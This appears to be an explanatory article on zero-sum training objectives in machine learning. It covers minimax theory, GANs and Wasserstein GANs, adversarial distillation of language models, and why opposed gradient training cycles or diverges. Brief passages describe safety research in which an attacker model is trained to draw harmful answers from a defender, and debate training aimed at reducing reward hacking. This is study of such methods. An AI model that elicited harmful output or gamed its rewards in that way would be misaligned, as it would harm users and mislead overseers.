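# Zero-Sum Training Objectives in Machine Learning and What Opposition Actually Produces

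## What a zero-sum training objective is

A zero-sum training objective is a rule for training two machine-learning models together so that whatever one model gains, the other loses. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. Programs for Go or poker improve by playing against copies of themselves. Developers of language models train an attacker to write prompts that draw harmful answers out of a defender. In debate training, a critic argues against another model's solution in front of a judge.

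The hope behind these methods is that rewarding one model for catching another's failures will keep both honest, or at least improve both. This hope needs testing for each method, because it combines claims that are not always true together. A model can improve under attack and still fail against the next attacker, and a perfectly trained critic can leave its human supervisors with no basis for judgment.

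### The game and its value

Game theory supplies the vocabulary. Each of two players chooses a strategy, meaning a complete plan for what to do in every situation the game can produce. Write *x* for one player's strategy, *y* for the other's, and *f(x, y)* for the amount that the first player pays the second. The objective is then

min over *x*, max over *y*, of *f(x, y)*.

The minimizer picks *x* to keep the payment small, assuming the maximizer will pick whichever *y* makes it largest. In machine learning, *x* and *y* usually stand for the parameters of two neural networks, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

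Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. If the coins match, Even takes Odd's penny; if they differ, Odd takes Even's. A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. In this game, best responses cycle forever. If Odd always shows heads, Even should show heads, but then Odd should switch to tails, Even should follow, and so on.

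The solution is a mixed strategy, which picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities. Let *x* be the probability that Odd shows heads and *y* the probability that Even does. Even's average winnings per round are then *f(x, y)* = (2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1). If either player shows heads with probability 1/2, one factor is zero and both players win nothing on average, whatever the other does. When both play this way, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the average payoff that each side can guarantee itself, whatever the other does, and in matching pennies it is zero for both.

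A player who departs from equilibrium becomes exploitable. If Even shows heads 60 percent of the time, Odd's best response is to show tails every round, which earns Odd a fifth of a penny per round on average. This amount is the exploitability of Even's strategy, meaning how much more a best-responding opponent can earn against it than against equilibrium play. No opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average, but such a strategy is often poor at beating a particular opponent. Against an Odd who always shows heads, an Even who flips a coin only breaks even on average, while an Even who noticed the habit would win a penny every round.

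### What the minimax theorem promises

A slightly larger game shows how randomizing helps both players. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, works through a penalty kick with invented but plausible numbers. The kicker and keeper each choose right, middle or left. With fixed choices, the kicker can guarantee only 5 goals in ten attempts, and the keeper can guarantee only that the kicker scores no more than 8. Where the result falls between 5 and 8 depends on who correctly guesses the other's choice. If both randomize, choosing right and left with probability 0.416 each and the middle with probability 0.168, the kicker can guarantee an average of about 7.2 goals in ten, and the keeper can hold the kicker to the same average.

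The French mathematician Émile Borel saw the importance of mixed strategies first, tried to prove that the gap always closes, failed, and came to doubt it. The proof came from von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"). His minimax theorem states that, under certain conditions,

min over *x* of max over *y* of *f(x, y)* = max over *y* of min over *x* of *f(x, y)*.

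The left side is the minimizer's loss when it commits to a strategy before the maximizer chooses, and the right side is its loss when the maximizer commits first. Equality means that going second brings no advantage. A player who adopts an equilibrium strategy therefore secures the value against every opponent, including opponents it has never met and opponents who know its strategy in advance. This guarantee is attractive to anyone training a model that strangers will attack, because a list of known attacks could not provide it.

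The form of the minimax theorem most often used in machine learning, which extends von Neumann's result, requires each player's set of strategies to be convex and compact, meaning that any blend of two allowed strategies is also allowed, and that the set is bounded and includes its edges. The payoff must also be convex in the minimizer's strategy and concave in the maximizer's, so that a blend of two strategies never does worse for a player than the average of the two. Mixed strategies over a finite list of moves always meet both conditions, so the theorem applies to matching pennies and the penalty kick.

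### Why neural networks fall outside it

Networks trained by gradients, meaning by repeated small changes to their parameters in the direction that improves the score, do not meet these conditions. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) identifies two failures in the GAN. First, the parameters are unbounded, so the strategy sets are not compact, though a developer can fix this by capping the weights. Second, because the players are neural networks, the payoff is not convex in one network's weights or concave in the other's, and averaging the weights of two good networks does not generally give a good network.

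An equilibrium may then not exist. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) proves that even some smooth payoff functions have no equilibrium in fixed (unmixed) strategies, either over the whole space or within a small neighbourhood. Finding a global equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

In principle, a developer could make the theorem apply again by letting each player randomize over a whole collection of networks. Gidel and colleagues regard that as impractical, and practitioners get good results from a single pair. They explain these results by noting that the payoff often has the shape the theorem requires when it is treated as a function of what the networks compute instead of their weights. A large enough network can also imitate an average of several smaller ones, so the set of functions that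 networks can compute is "almost convex". From this they prove that, for a large class of games, a single pair of networks can reach an approximate equilibrium. However, this equilibrium is between players of limited capacity, so the guarantee covers only opponents that the chosen kind of network can represent, not bigger or differently built attackers.

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) note in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* that gradient methods in these games often become unstable, cycle or diverge. They measure distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's strategy stayed fixed. This is exploitability summed over both players, and it is zero only at equilibrium. For one family of games, they prove that training brings the gap as close to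 zero as desired with high probability. The proof covers two-layer networks with random starting weights and players that take turns updating. The width it requires grows with the cube of the number of training examples, which is a trillion for ten thousand examples. The result advances the theory, but it does not show that a large language model trained against an opponent has come near an equilibrium.

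### From a payoff to a training signal

Putting opposition into training takes surprisingly little machinery. Both models act, something scores the outcome with a single number, and the developer hands that number to one model with a plus sign and to the other with a minus sign. Where the score is a smooth function of both networks' parameters, as in a GAN, the basic rule is gradient descent-ascent:

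*x* ← *x* − *η* · (gradient of *f* with respect to *x*)

*y* ← *y* + *η* · (gradient of *f* with respect to *y*)

Here *η* is a small step size. One network is updated to decrease the shared objective and the other to increase it. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes on deep learning, explains that GAN training differs from ordinary training because each network's target changes whenever the other network is updated.

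Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models and game-playing models because written text and game moves do not change smoothly. The model acts, receives a number called the reward for the result, and adjusts its parameters so that actions with high reward become more likely, which means it learns only what the reward measures. The reward can come from the rules of a game, a program that checks answers, or another model acting as judge.

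In a strictly zero-sum game, the two rewards always add to zero. Rewards can be opposed without meeting this condition. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a zero-sum system in which a defender model learns to maximize a safety reward and an attacker learns to minimize it.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to a fixed number, which need not be zero. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives one debater the share *r* of a judge's votes and its opponent 1 − *r*, so the total is always one. Subtracting a constant from a player's reward does not change which of its strategies is best, so the equilibria are the same as in the zero-sum version. In practice, the rewards are rarely purely constant-sum. For example, the same debaters also lose reward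 for badly formatted or overlong replies, and their opponents gain nothing when this happens.

A game is general-sum when the players' rewards conflict but their total varies, so the players may share some interests. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward a verifier for answering yes-or-no questions correctly and a prover for getting the verifier to answer yes. The two therefore have the same goal when the correct answer is yes and opposing goals when it is no.

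Developers sometimes deliberately choose objectives that aren't zero-sum. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that an attacker rewarded for any failure of the defender can win too easily by provoking gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for making the defender treat a harmless request as harmful, or a harmful one as harmless.

Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game, whether zero-sum or general-sum, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. But the minimax theorem does not apply to general-sum games, so an equilibrium strategy is only guaranteed to be a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy. It may do badly against other strategies.

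### Three products of opposition

Opposition can yield three quite different things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of another.

The most common effect of opposition is optimization pressure. The opponent keeps finding examples on which the model still fails, which gives training more errors to correct. This pressure does not depend on reaching an equilibrium or on any theorem. Detecting it requires a measure that the game itself does not use, such as strength against human players or accuracy on questions with known answers.

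The minimax theorem describes a much stronger result, a guarantee against opponents. *Chasing Moving Targets* contains a theorem of this type, which states that if attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt is safe. The theorem applies only if they reach that equilibrium. Even then, according to *MAGIC* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of game, it bounds only the defender's average reward on a prompt, so the defender can still occasionally give a harmful answer. A win rate against the training partner is not evidence of a guarantee. The relevant test is to freeze the model and train a new opponent against it. This estimates a lower bound on the model's exploitability, because a stronger opponent might do more damage.

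A third question is whether the game gives useful information to the overseer, the person who must decide whether to trust an output. It does if the overseer judges more accurately with the models' statements than without them. A critic may put strong pressure on a generator without helping the overseer in this way. Some games have equilibria in which the models' statements don't help. Anil and colleagues point out that a verifier who ignores the prover completely can be part of a Nash equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

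### Two early programs

Training by opposition is nearly as old as machine learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), by Arthur Samuel of IBM, describes a program that learned by splitting itself into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring board positions after every move, while Beta kept one formula for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. When Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three black marks the program removed the most important term from Alpha's formula to get it unstuck.

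By Samuel's account, the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player" after 28 games, so the optimization pressure was real. Samuel was right to judge the program by its play against people, because Alpha's own record would have misled him. Alpha won six of games 8 to 14, when the play was still rather bad, and lost five of the last seven, when it was at its best, because Beta had been improving too. The early program also drew false lessons from its opponent's blunders, and after 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one.

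Samuel had fixed by hand the sign of the term that counts pieces. With that sign reversed, he wrote, the program would learn to play "give-away" checkers, and would get better and better at it. In every method of this kind, opposition improves play at whatever the payoff rewards, so someone outside the game has to get the payoff right.

In the 1990s researchers pursued the idea as competitive coevolution, in which two populations of candidate solutions evolve against each other. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used it to search for short sorting networks, fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put any 16 numbers in order. Ordinary simulated evolution, with 65,536 networks over up to 5,000 generations, found no network shorter than 65 steps. Hillis saw two causes. The population got stuck on decent solutions, and after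 a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the tests no longer separated good networks from slightly worse ones.

He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases and scored a point for each one that the opposing network failed to sort. Whenever many networks shared a flaw, the parasites that exposed it multiplied, and selection then favored networks without it. The best result fell to 61 steps, one more than the best known at the time.

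The parasites put pressure on the networks to improve, but they are not needed to verify that a finished network sorts correctly. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts every sequence of numbers, so a complete check of a 16-input network takes 65,536 tests. Few of the tasks on which developers now train models against each other can be checked this completely.

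## How a generator learns from a discriminator trained against it

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, in which the generator is trained without direct access to real images. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition improving both until the fakes pass as genuine. Unlike real police, the discriminator in effect gives the generator corrections, because its gradients indicate how to change each generated image to make it more convincing.

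### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of noise vectors, each a list of random numbers *z*. The generator *G* turns each one into an image *G(z)*. The discriminator *D* takes an image *x* (from here on, *x* is an image and not a strategy) and outputs *D(x)*, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the image is real. The objective is

min over *G*, max over *D*, of *V(D, G)* = E[log *D(x)*] + E[log(1 − *D(G(z))*)],

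where the first average E runs over real images and the second over noise. A discriminator that gives 1 to every real image and 0 to every fake reaches the highest possible score, zero. One that always answers 1/2 scores −log 4, or about −1.39.

In gradient descent-ascent, the discriminator takes a gradient step to increase *V*, and then the generator takes one on fresh noise to decrease it. Only the second average in *V* depends on the generator. Ideally the discriminator would finish learning before each generator update, but that would take too much computation and would lead to overfitting on a limited set of images. Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternated one update of each.

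### What the best discriminator computes

Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator trains to its optimum. Write *p_data(x)* for how likely the image *x* is among real images and *p_g(x)* for how likely it is among generated ones. The contribution of *x* to the objective is then

*p_data(x)* log *D(x)* + *p_g(x)* log(1 − *D(x)*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *D(x)* to zero gives *p_data(x)*/*D(x)* = *p_g(x)*/(1 − *D(x)*), and so the optimal discriminator is

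*D\*(x)* = *p_data(x)* / (*p_data(x)* + *p_g(x)*).

The optimal discriminator *D\** gives a score of 3/4 to an image that is three times as common among the real images as among the fakes. In general, the odds *D\**/(1 − *D\**) equal the ratio *p_data*/*p_g*. A network trained only to tell real images from fakes therefore learns to estimate how the distribution of real photographs compares with the generator's, even though nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of real photographs.

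The next step is to put *D\** back into the objective. Let *m* be the average of the two distributions, so that *p_data* + *p_g* = 2*m*. Each logarithm then splits into log(*p*/*m*) − log 2, and the two −log 2 terms add up to −log 4. What remains is a sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences. The divergence KL(*p*‖*q*) is the average, over samples from *p*, of log(*p*/*q*), and it measures how badly *q* stands in for *p*. Half the sum of KL(*p_data*‖*m*) and KL(*p_g*‖*m*) is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, so

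*V(D\*, G)* = −log 4 + 2 JSD(*p_data*, *p_g*).

The JSD is zero when the two distributions are identical and at most log 2. Against a perfect discriminator, the generator is therefore minimizing a measure of distance from the real data. The objective reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when the generator's distribution matches the data distribution exactly. *D\** is then 1/2 for every image, so it can't help an overseer tell generated images from real ones.

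Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point, under the idealized assumptions that the networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update makes a small change directly to the distribution *p_g*. Real training changes the generator's weights instead. The proof doesn't cover that case, so they justified it by the good performance of neural networks in practice.

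### Why the discriminator's gradient teaches

By the chain rule, the generator's gradient is the product of two factors. The first measures how the discriminator's score changes with each pixel, and the second measures how each pixel changes with each of the generator's weights. The discriminator supplies the first factor, which gives the generator a direction in which to change every pixel of every fake. This is much more information than a single real-or-fake judgment would provide.

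Suppose the data are single numbers instead of images. The real data are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the generator's outputs are normally distributed around 2 with the same standard deviation. The best discriminator is then a falling curve, *D\*(x)* = 1/(1 + e^(2*x* − 2)). At *x* = 2 it gives 0.12, and smaller values of *x* score higher, so the gradient pushes the output down towards the real data. As the two distributions come together, the curve flattens and the gradient shrinks to zero.

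### When the signal dies

If both clusters shrink to a standard deviation of 0.1 while their centres stay at 0 and 2, the best discriminator hardly ever makes a mistake. At *x* = 2 its score is about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the gradient that reaches the generator is about 10⁻⁸⁵, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning rounds to zero. The output is as wrong as before, but the scores at 2, 1.9 and 1.8 are now all practically zero, so they no longer indicate which way to go.

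Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that this is the usual situation for images. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can produce images only on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, whereas a 64-by-64-pixel colour image is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Real images also seem to lie close to a thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never overlap in more than a negligible part, so a perfect discriminator exists, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere on both. The JSD therefore stays at log 2 however close the surfaces are, even if the generated images look excellent.

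They also proved a limit on the generator's gradient when the discriminator is close to perfect. If *ε* measures the discriminator's distance from the perfect one, and *M* limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights, the gradient is smaller than *Mε*/(1 − *ε*). To test this, they trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100 percent in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained longest, whose images were very good. After 4,000 updates the generator's gradient had shrunk by five orders of magnitude in what they call the best case.

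The proof that the generator minimizes a sensible distance assumes an optimal discriminator, but the generator stops learning once the discriminator is optimal. Developers who use the original objective therefore have to train the discriminator well but stop short of the optimum.

### Two repairs

Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed the weak gradient early in training and offered a remedy in the same paper. The generator stops minimizing E[log(1 − *D(G(z))*)] and instead maximizes

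E[log *D(G(z))*].

Both versions reward the generator for raising *D*, and both have the same fixed point. Near *D* = 0, however, log(1 − *D*) is almost flat, while log *D* is very steep. In the toy case with narrow clusters, switching to log *D* raises the gradient at *x* = 2 from about 10⁻⁸⁵ to 200. Practitioners call the log *D* version the non-saturating loss, and it became the standard choice. The usual GAN is not strictly zero-sum, because the generator's loss is no longer the discriminator's with the sign reversed.

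The repair introduces new problems. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that when the discriminator is optimal and both distributions are spread out enough to have densities, the new gradient minimizes KL(*p_g*‖*p_data*) − 2 JSD. Because the JSD term is subtracted, it pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term penalizes the generator heavily for images that look fake and very little for never producing some kinds of real image, which is one source of mode collapse. The updates also become erratic as the discriminator nears its optimum. If its remaining errors are random noise, each coordinate of the generator's update follows a distribution with infinite variance. The proof assumes that the noise in the score and the noise in its slope are independent, which Arjovsky and Bottou concede is too strong. In their experiments, the gradients still grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved,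 and image quality fell.

A more thorough repair changes the distance itself. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats one distribution as a pile of earth and the other as the shape that the pile should take. It is the least work, counted as mass times distance, that turns one into the other:

*W(p_data, p_g)* = min over transport plans of E[‖*x* − *y*‖],

where a plan pairs each real *x* with a generated *y*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the simplest comparison. Put all the real data at the point 0 and all the generated data at the point *t*. The JSD is log 2 for every *t* other than zero, so it gives no hint that moving closer would help. The Wasserstein distance is simply the gap between the two points, and it shrinks steadily as they approach.

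Searching all transport plans is not feasible. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, used an equivalent formula that looks much more like a GAN:

*W(p_data, p_g)* = max over *f* of E[*f(x)*] − E[*f(G(z))*],

where *f* ranges over functions whose output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. The network that plays *f* gives a score without an upper or lower limit in place of a probability, so the paper calls it a critic. The limit on its slope does the work. A critic that cannot jump from low scores to high ones must climb gradually from the fakes to the real data, and a gradual climb has a usable gradient all along the way. In the toy case, *f(x)* = −*x* is the best critic whether the clusters are wide or narrow. More training of the critic therefore improves the signal, and Arjovsky and colleagues updated it five times for each generator update.

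Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's steepness by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do it. Later developers have preferred to penalize steep gradients or rescale the weight matrices. All of these methods are approximate, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that none of them makes the game convex or guarantees that a neural critic has found the true optimum. In the experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, the Wasserstein critic's loss fell as the images got better, so developers could use it to follow progress, which they could not do with the original discriminator's loss.

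### What opposition delivered in image generation

Researchers usually score image generators by the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. A pretrained image classifier called Inception turns real and generated images into lists of features, and the FID compares the mean and spread of the two sets, with lower scores being better. GANs aren't trained on the FID, so it can serve as an independent test of whether training against a discriminator improved the generator.

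By this test GANs did very well, and they produced each image with a single run of the network. They were displaced by diffusion models, which start from noise and remove a little of it at a time. A diffusion model's network learns from ordinary prediction errors and has no opponent. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. A leading GAN, BigGAN-deep, had an FID of 4.06. The diffusion model ADM reached 2.91 with 250 runs of the network per image, and the later EDM reached 2.23 with 79. On 256-pixel faces, though, the GAN StyleGAN2 scored 3.78, better than several diffusion models in the same comparison.

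Huang and colleagues blame the decline on a reputation for unstable training, which kept GAN designers using network architectures from about 2015 that relied on tricks. They removed the tricks from StyleGAN2 and rebuilt it as R3GAN. Its discriminator scores each fake relative to a real image, and the training penalizes steep discriminator gradients on both real and generated images. In a short training run on faces, the stripped network had an FID of 12.46. The new loss lowered this only to 11.65, and modern network design then lowered it to 7.05, against 7.52 for the original StyleGAN2, so the main benefit of the stable loss was to make the better networks trainable. Fully trained, R3GAN scored 2.75 on the faces and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 pixels, narrowly ahead of EDM, which runs its network 79 times to R3GAN's one. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet images or on generating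 images from text. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies it to embryo images, where training data are scarce.

In 2025 and 2026, adversarial losses have mostly been used to speed up diffusion models. Developers distill a trained diffusion model by teaching a copy of it to produce in one or a few steps what the original produces in many. Xu and Wang (2026), in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation*, first train a three-step model, FiST, to imitate a many-step teacher. They then drop the teacher and train against a discriminator that compares the outputs with real images, plus a classifier that checks whether each image fits its label. This adversarial stage lowered the FID from 5.23 to 1.11. Without the classifier, the FID still fell to 1.22, so most of the improvement came from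 the discriminator.

The table compares FiST with other models on ImageNet at 256 pixels, using results mostly from Xu and Wang's comparison. GenFirst is the best many-step model there. W-Flow, from *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), produces images in one step and is trained without an opponent. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a very deep one-step generator against a discriminator. The last model, iMF with a Fréchet loss, was trained directly on a version of the distance that FID measures.

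| Model | Trained against a discriminator? | Steps per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenFirst | No | 250 | 0.97 |
| FiST | Yes, after distillation | 3 | 1.11 |
| W-Flow | No | 1 | 1.29 |
| FiST, one-step version | Yes, after distillation | 1 | 1.47 |
| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | Yes | 1 | 1.94 |
| iMF with Fréchet loss | No | 1 | 0.72 |

Adversarial refinement comes close to the best many-step quality with a small fraction of the compute, but W-Flow gets better single-step results without it. The lowest score in the table is the hardest to interpret because the model was trained on the same measure used to score it, so the measure is no longer an independent test.

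Adversarial training also scales to text-to-image models. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) turned SDXL, a widely used diffusion model, into a one-step generator with a single adversarial loss and real photographs. The generator reached an FID of 11.03, against 19.29 for the many-step original, and matched the best score of DMD2, a leading rival method, with less than a ninth of the computing time. The FID probably overstates the improvement, because two models that predict which images people prefer scored the new generator almost the same as SDXL (28.58 against 28.33 on one, 22.13 against 22.11 on the other). With another model, SD3.5-M, the FID improved again but both preference scores fell slightly.

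Their experiments also show that a critic's confidence is a poor measure of image quality. The ROAD critic passes images through a frozen, pretrained vision network, whose features go through a random mixing step before the trainable part scores them. When the mixing stayed fixed, the images improved quickly and then slowly got worse, while the critic kept separating real from generated images by a wide, steady margin of about 5. When Li and colleagues replaced the mixing with a new random draw, the margin fell to about zero. The critic had learned to detect generated images only under the mixing used in training. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08, and a better gradient penalty brought it to 11.03.

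A stronger discriminator did not always produce a better generator. The middle-sized version of the frozen vision network gave the best FID, 12.08, compared with 15.14 for the smaller version and 16.33 for the larger one. Li and colleagues attributed this to the balance between the generator and the discriminator. A poor discriminator can also fail to improve the generator at all, as happened in the adversarial stage when Xu and Wang used a frozen network with weaker features for both the distillation and the discriminator.

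### Learning from a critic of text

Adversarial distillation of language models trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" whose owner releases only its text. A critic learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and its score becomes the student's reward. The student receives only this score, so it learns which of its answers scored higher but not how to change them, whereas a GAN's generator receives detailed corrections.

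In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and trained the critic to minimize −log *σ*(*D*(teacher's answer) − *D*(student's answer)), where *D* is the critic's score and *σ* maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Their largest student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, rose from 50.0 to 52.1 on a score given by GPT-4o. Ordinary training on the teacher's answers reached 50.6, and the teacher itself scored 51.7. The student's higher score does not make it GPT-5-Chat's equal, because it started only 1.7 points behind and the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. The improvement over ordinary training is more convincing, because it appeared for all five students on all four test sets, and human raters mostly preferred the adversarially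 trained models.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved what such a critic computes at its optimum. For a given prompt, an answer's score is a constant plus the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability of giving that answer to the student's. *D\** contains the same ratio. If the teacher gives answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent, and the student does the reverse, A scores log 16, or about 2.8, higher than B. The gap closes once the student gives A as often as the teacher does. The reward measures resemblance to the teacher, so correctness counts only as far as the teacher tends to be correct.

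Since the ratio depends on the student, the critic has to keep learning as the student changes. Chi and colleagues trained a critic, froze it, and used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (pieces of words) that looked nothing like the teacher's. A student facing a continually retrained critic showed no such behaviour over thousands of steps. But a critic trained only on the student's newest answers can stop recognising faults that the student has temporarily stopped making. When Ma and colleagues filled half of each critic batch with earlier student answers, the students' win rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points with the same amount of critic training.

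Text critics can also become too accurate too early in training. When Chi and colleagues skipped the student's initial round of ordinary training, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the critic telling the two models apart too easily at the start. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, guard against a similar problem in robot control, where critic outputs stuck at 0 or 1 would destabilize the reward.

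A critic can be accurate and still teach the generator nothing. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to write reasoning that might lead from a question to a known answer, in the style of the Qwen model family, and used a critic to tell this reasoning from genuine Qwen reasoning. The first critic was smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps it had "fitted shortcuts". It did well on pairs it had not seen, but the generator learned nothing from it. Wang gives no figures for this run and does not name the shortcuts. The small critic plausibly relied on superficial marks of the generated text, so its score did not reflect the reasoning itself. The final critic was at least as large as the generator, and Wang stopped its initial training as soon as it rated the genuine text at least 0.2 more probable than the fake.

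Five rounds of adversarial training followed, each with 5,000 new pieces of reasoning. The critic trained on the pieces that fooled it, and the generator learned from those that did not. A separate model, GPT-6.1-SOL, rated how likely each piece was to be genuine. The generator's average rose from 0.54 to 0.68, while genuine Qwen reasoning averaged 0.66. When the critic picked the best of four attempts, the average reached 0.82. Generated text cannot be more genuine than actual Qwen reasoning, so at that point the rating was measuring how typical the text looked. Wang notes that these scores measure authenticity, not correctness.

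To test whether the invented reasoning made good training material, Wang trained one student on the reasoning and answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and another on the same answers with generated reasoning. The second student scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher on two coding tests. Each result comes from a single training run, and the first student's score on one of the tests swung between 34 and 66 percent during training, so the smaller gain in particular may be noise. Wang also did not train a student on the generator's output from before the adversarial rounds, so even a real gain could have come from the ordinary training that preceded them.

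## Why opposed training can cycle or diverge instead of settling

The proof that a GAN's generator comes to match the real data assumes that the discriminator is trained to its optimum before every generator update. In practice, each network is updated against a version of the other that soon changes. Gradient descent-ascent can then circle an equilibrium forever or move steadily away from it, even in a game simple enough for the minimax theorem to apply.

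### The game *xy*, worked by hand

Suppose one player picks a number *x* to make the product *xy* small, while the other picks *y* to make it large. Matching pennies has the same form, since its payoff, (2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1), is also a product of two numbers, each controlled by one player. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0.

The gradient of *xy* is *y* with respect to *x*, and *x* with respect to *y*. With step size *h*, simultaneous gradient descent-ascent is therefore

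*x* ← *x* − *hy*, *y* ← *y* + *hx*,

where both updates use the old values. From *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, with *h* = 0.1, the players move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(*x* − *hy*)² + (*y* + *hx*)² = (1 + *h*²)(*x*² + *y*²),

because the two terms in *xy* cancel. Every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + *h*², wherever the players start. With *h* = 0.1 the distance itself grows by about 64 percent in 100 steps. A smaller step slows the growth but never reverses it. The direction of movement, (−*y*, *x*), is always at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium, so each step follows the tangent of a circle and ends slightly outside it.

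Many developers update the two networks in turn, so that *y* responds to the new *x*. The quantity *x*² − *hxy* + *y*² then stays constant from step to step. For any *h* below 2, this confines the players to an ellipse, so they never converge to the centre. When *h* = 0.1, the ellipse is nearly a circle, and the players go round it about once every 63 steps.

The extragradient method takes a trial step first. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with the gradient from the trial point:

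*x* ← *x* − *h*(*y* + *hx*) = (1 − *h*²)*x* − *hy*

*y* ← *y* + *h*(*x* − *hy*) = (1 − *h*²)*y* + *hx*.

The cross terms cancel again, so each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − *h*²)² + *h*² = 1 − *h*² + *h*⁴, which is less than 1 for every step size below 1. The trial point is a little further round the circle, where the direction of movement points slightly inward relative to the current point.

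This takes two gradient computations per step. Optimistic methods need only one because they reuse the previous gradient as a forecast. Each player moves by twice its current gradient minus its last one. The table gives the distance from equilibrium after 100 steps with *h* = 0.1, starting from (1, 0).

| Method | Gradients per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1.64 |
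| Alternating | 1 | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.61 |

Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, saw the same behaviours when they trained a very small GAN on 50,000 small photographs. The discriminator had one layer, and the generator could only shift random noise. Simultaneous updates spiralled outward, alternating updates entered a stable cycle, and extragradient converged.

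### Why the average can converge when the players do not

Players who circle an equilibrium are, on average, at its centre. Each update subtracts *hy* from *x*, so adding up *T* updates shows that the average of *y* over the run is

(*x*₀ − *x*_T) / (*hT*),

where *x*₀ is the starting value and *x*_T the final one. With alternating updates *x*_T stays bounded, so the average shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1 from (1, 0), the average of *y* is within about 0.02 of zero, while *y* itself is still swinging between −1 and 1. With simultaneous updates and a fixed step size, *x*_T grows exponentially and the average fails as well. It recovers if the developer uses smaller steps for longer runs. With *h* = 1/√*T*, for example, the distance grows by a factor of at most 1.65 over the whole run.

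This is a case of a general result known since the 1990s and restated in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026). If both players in a zero-sum game use no-regret algorithms, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm is no-regret if its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

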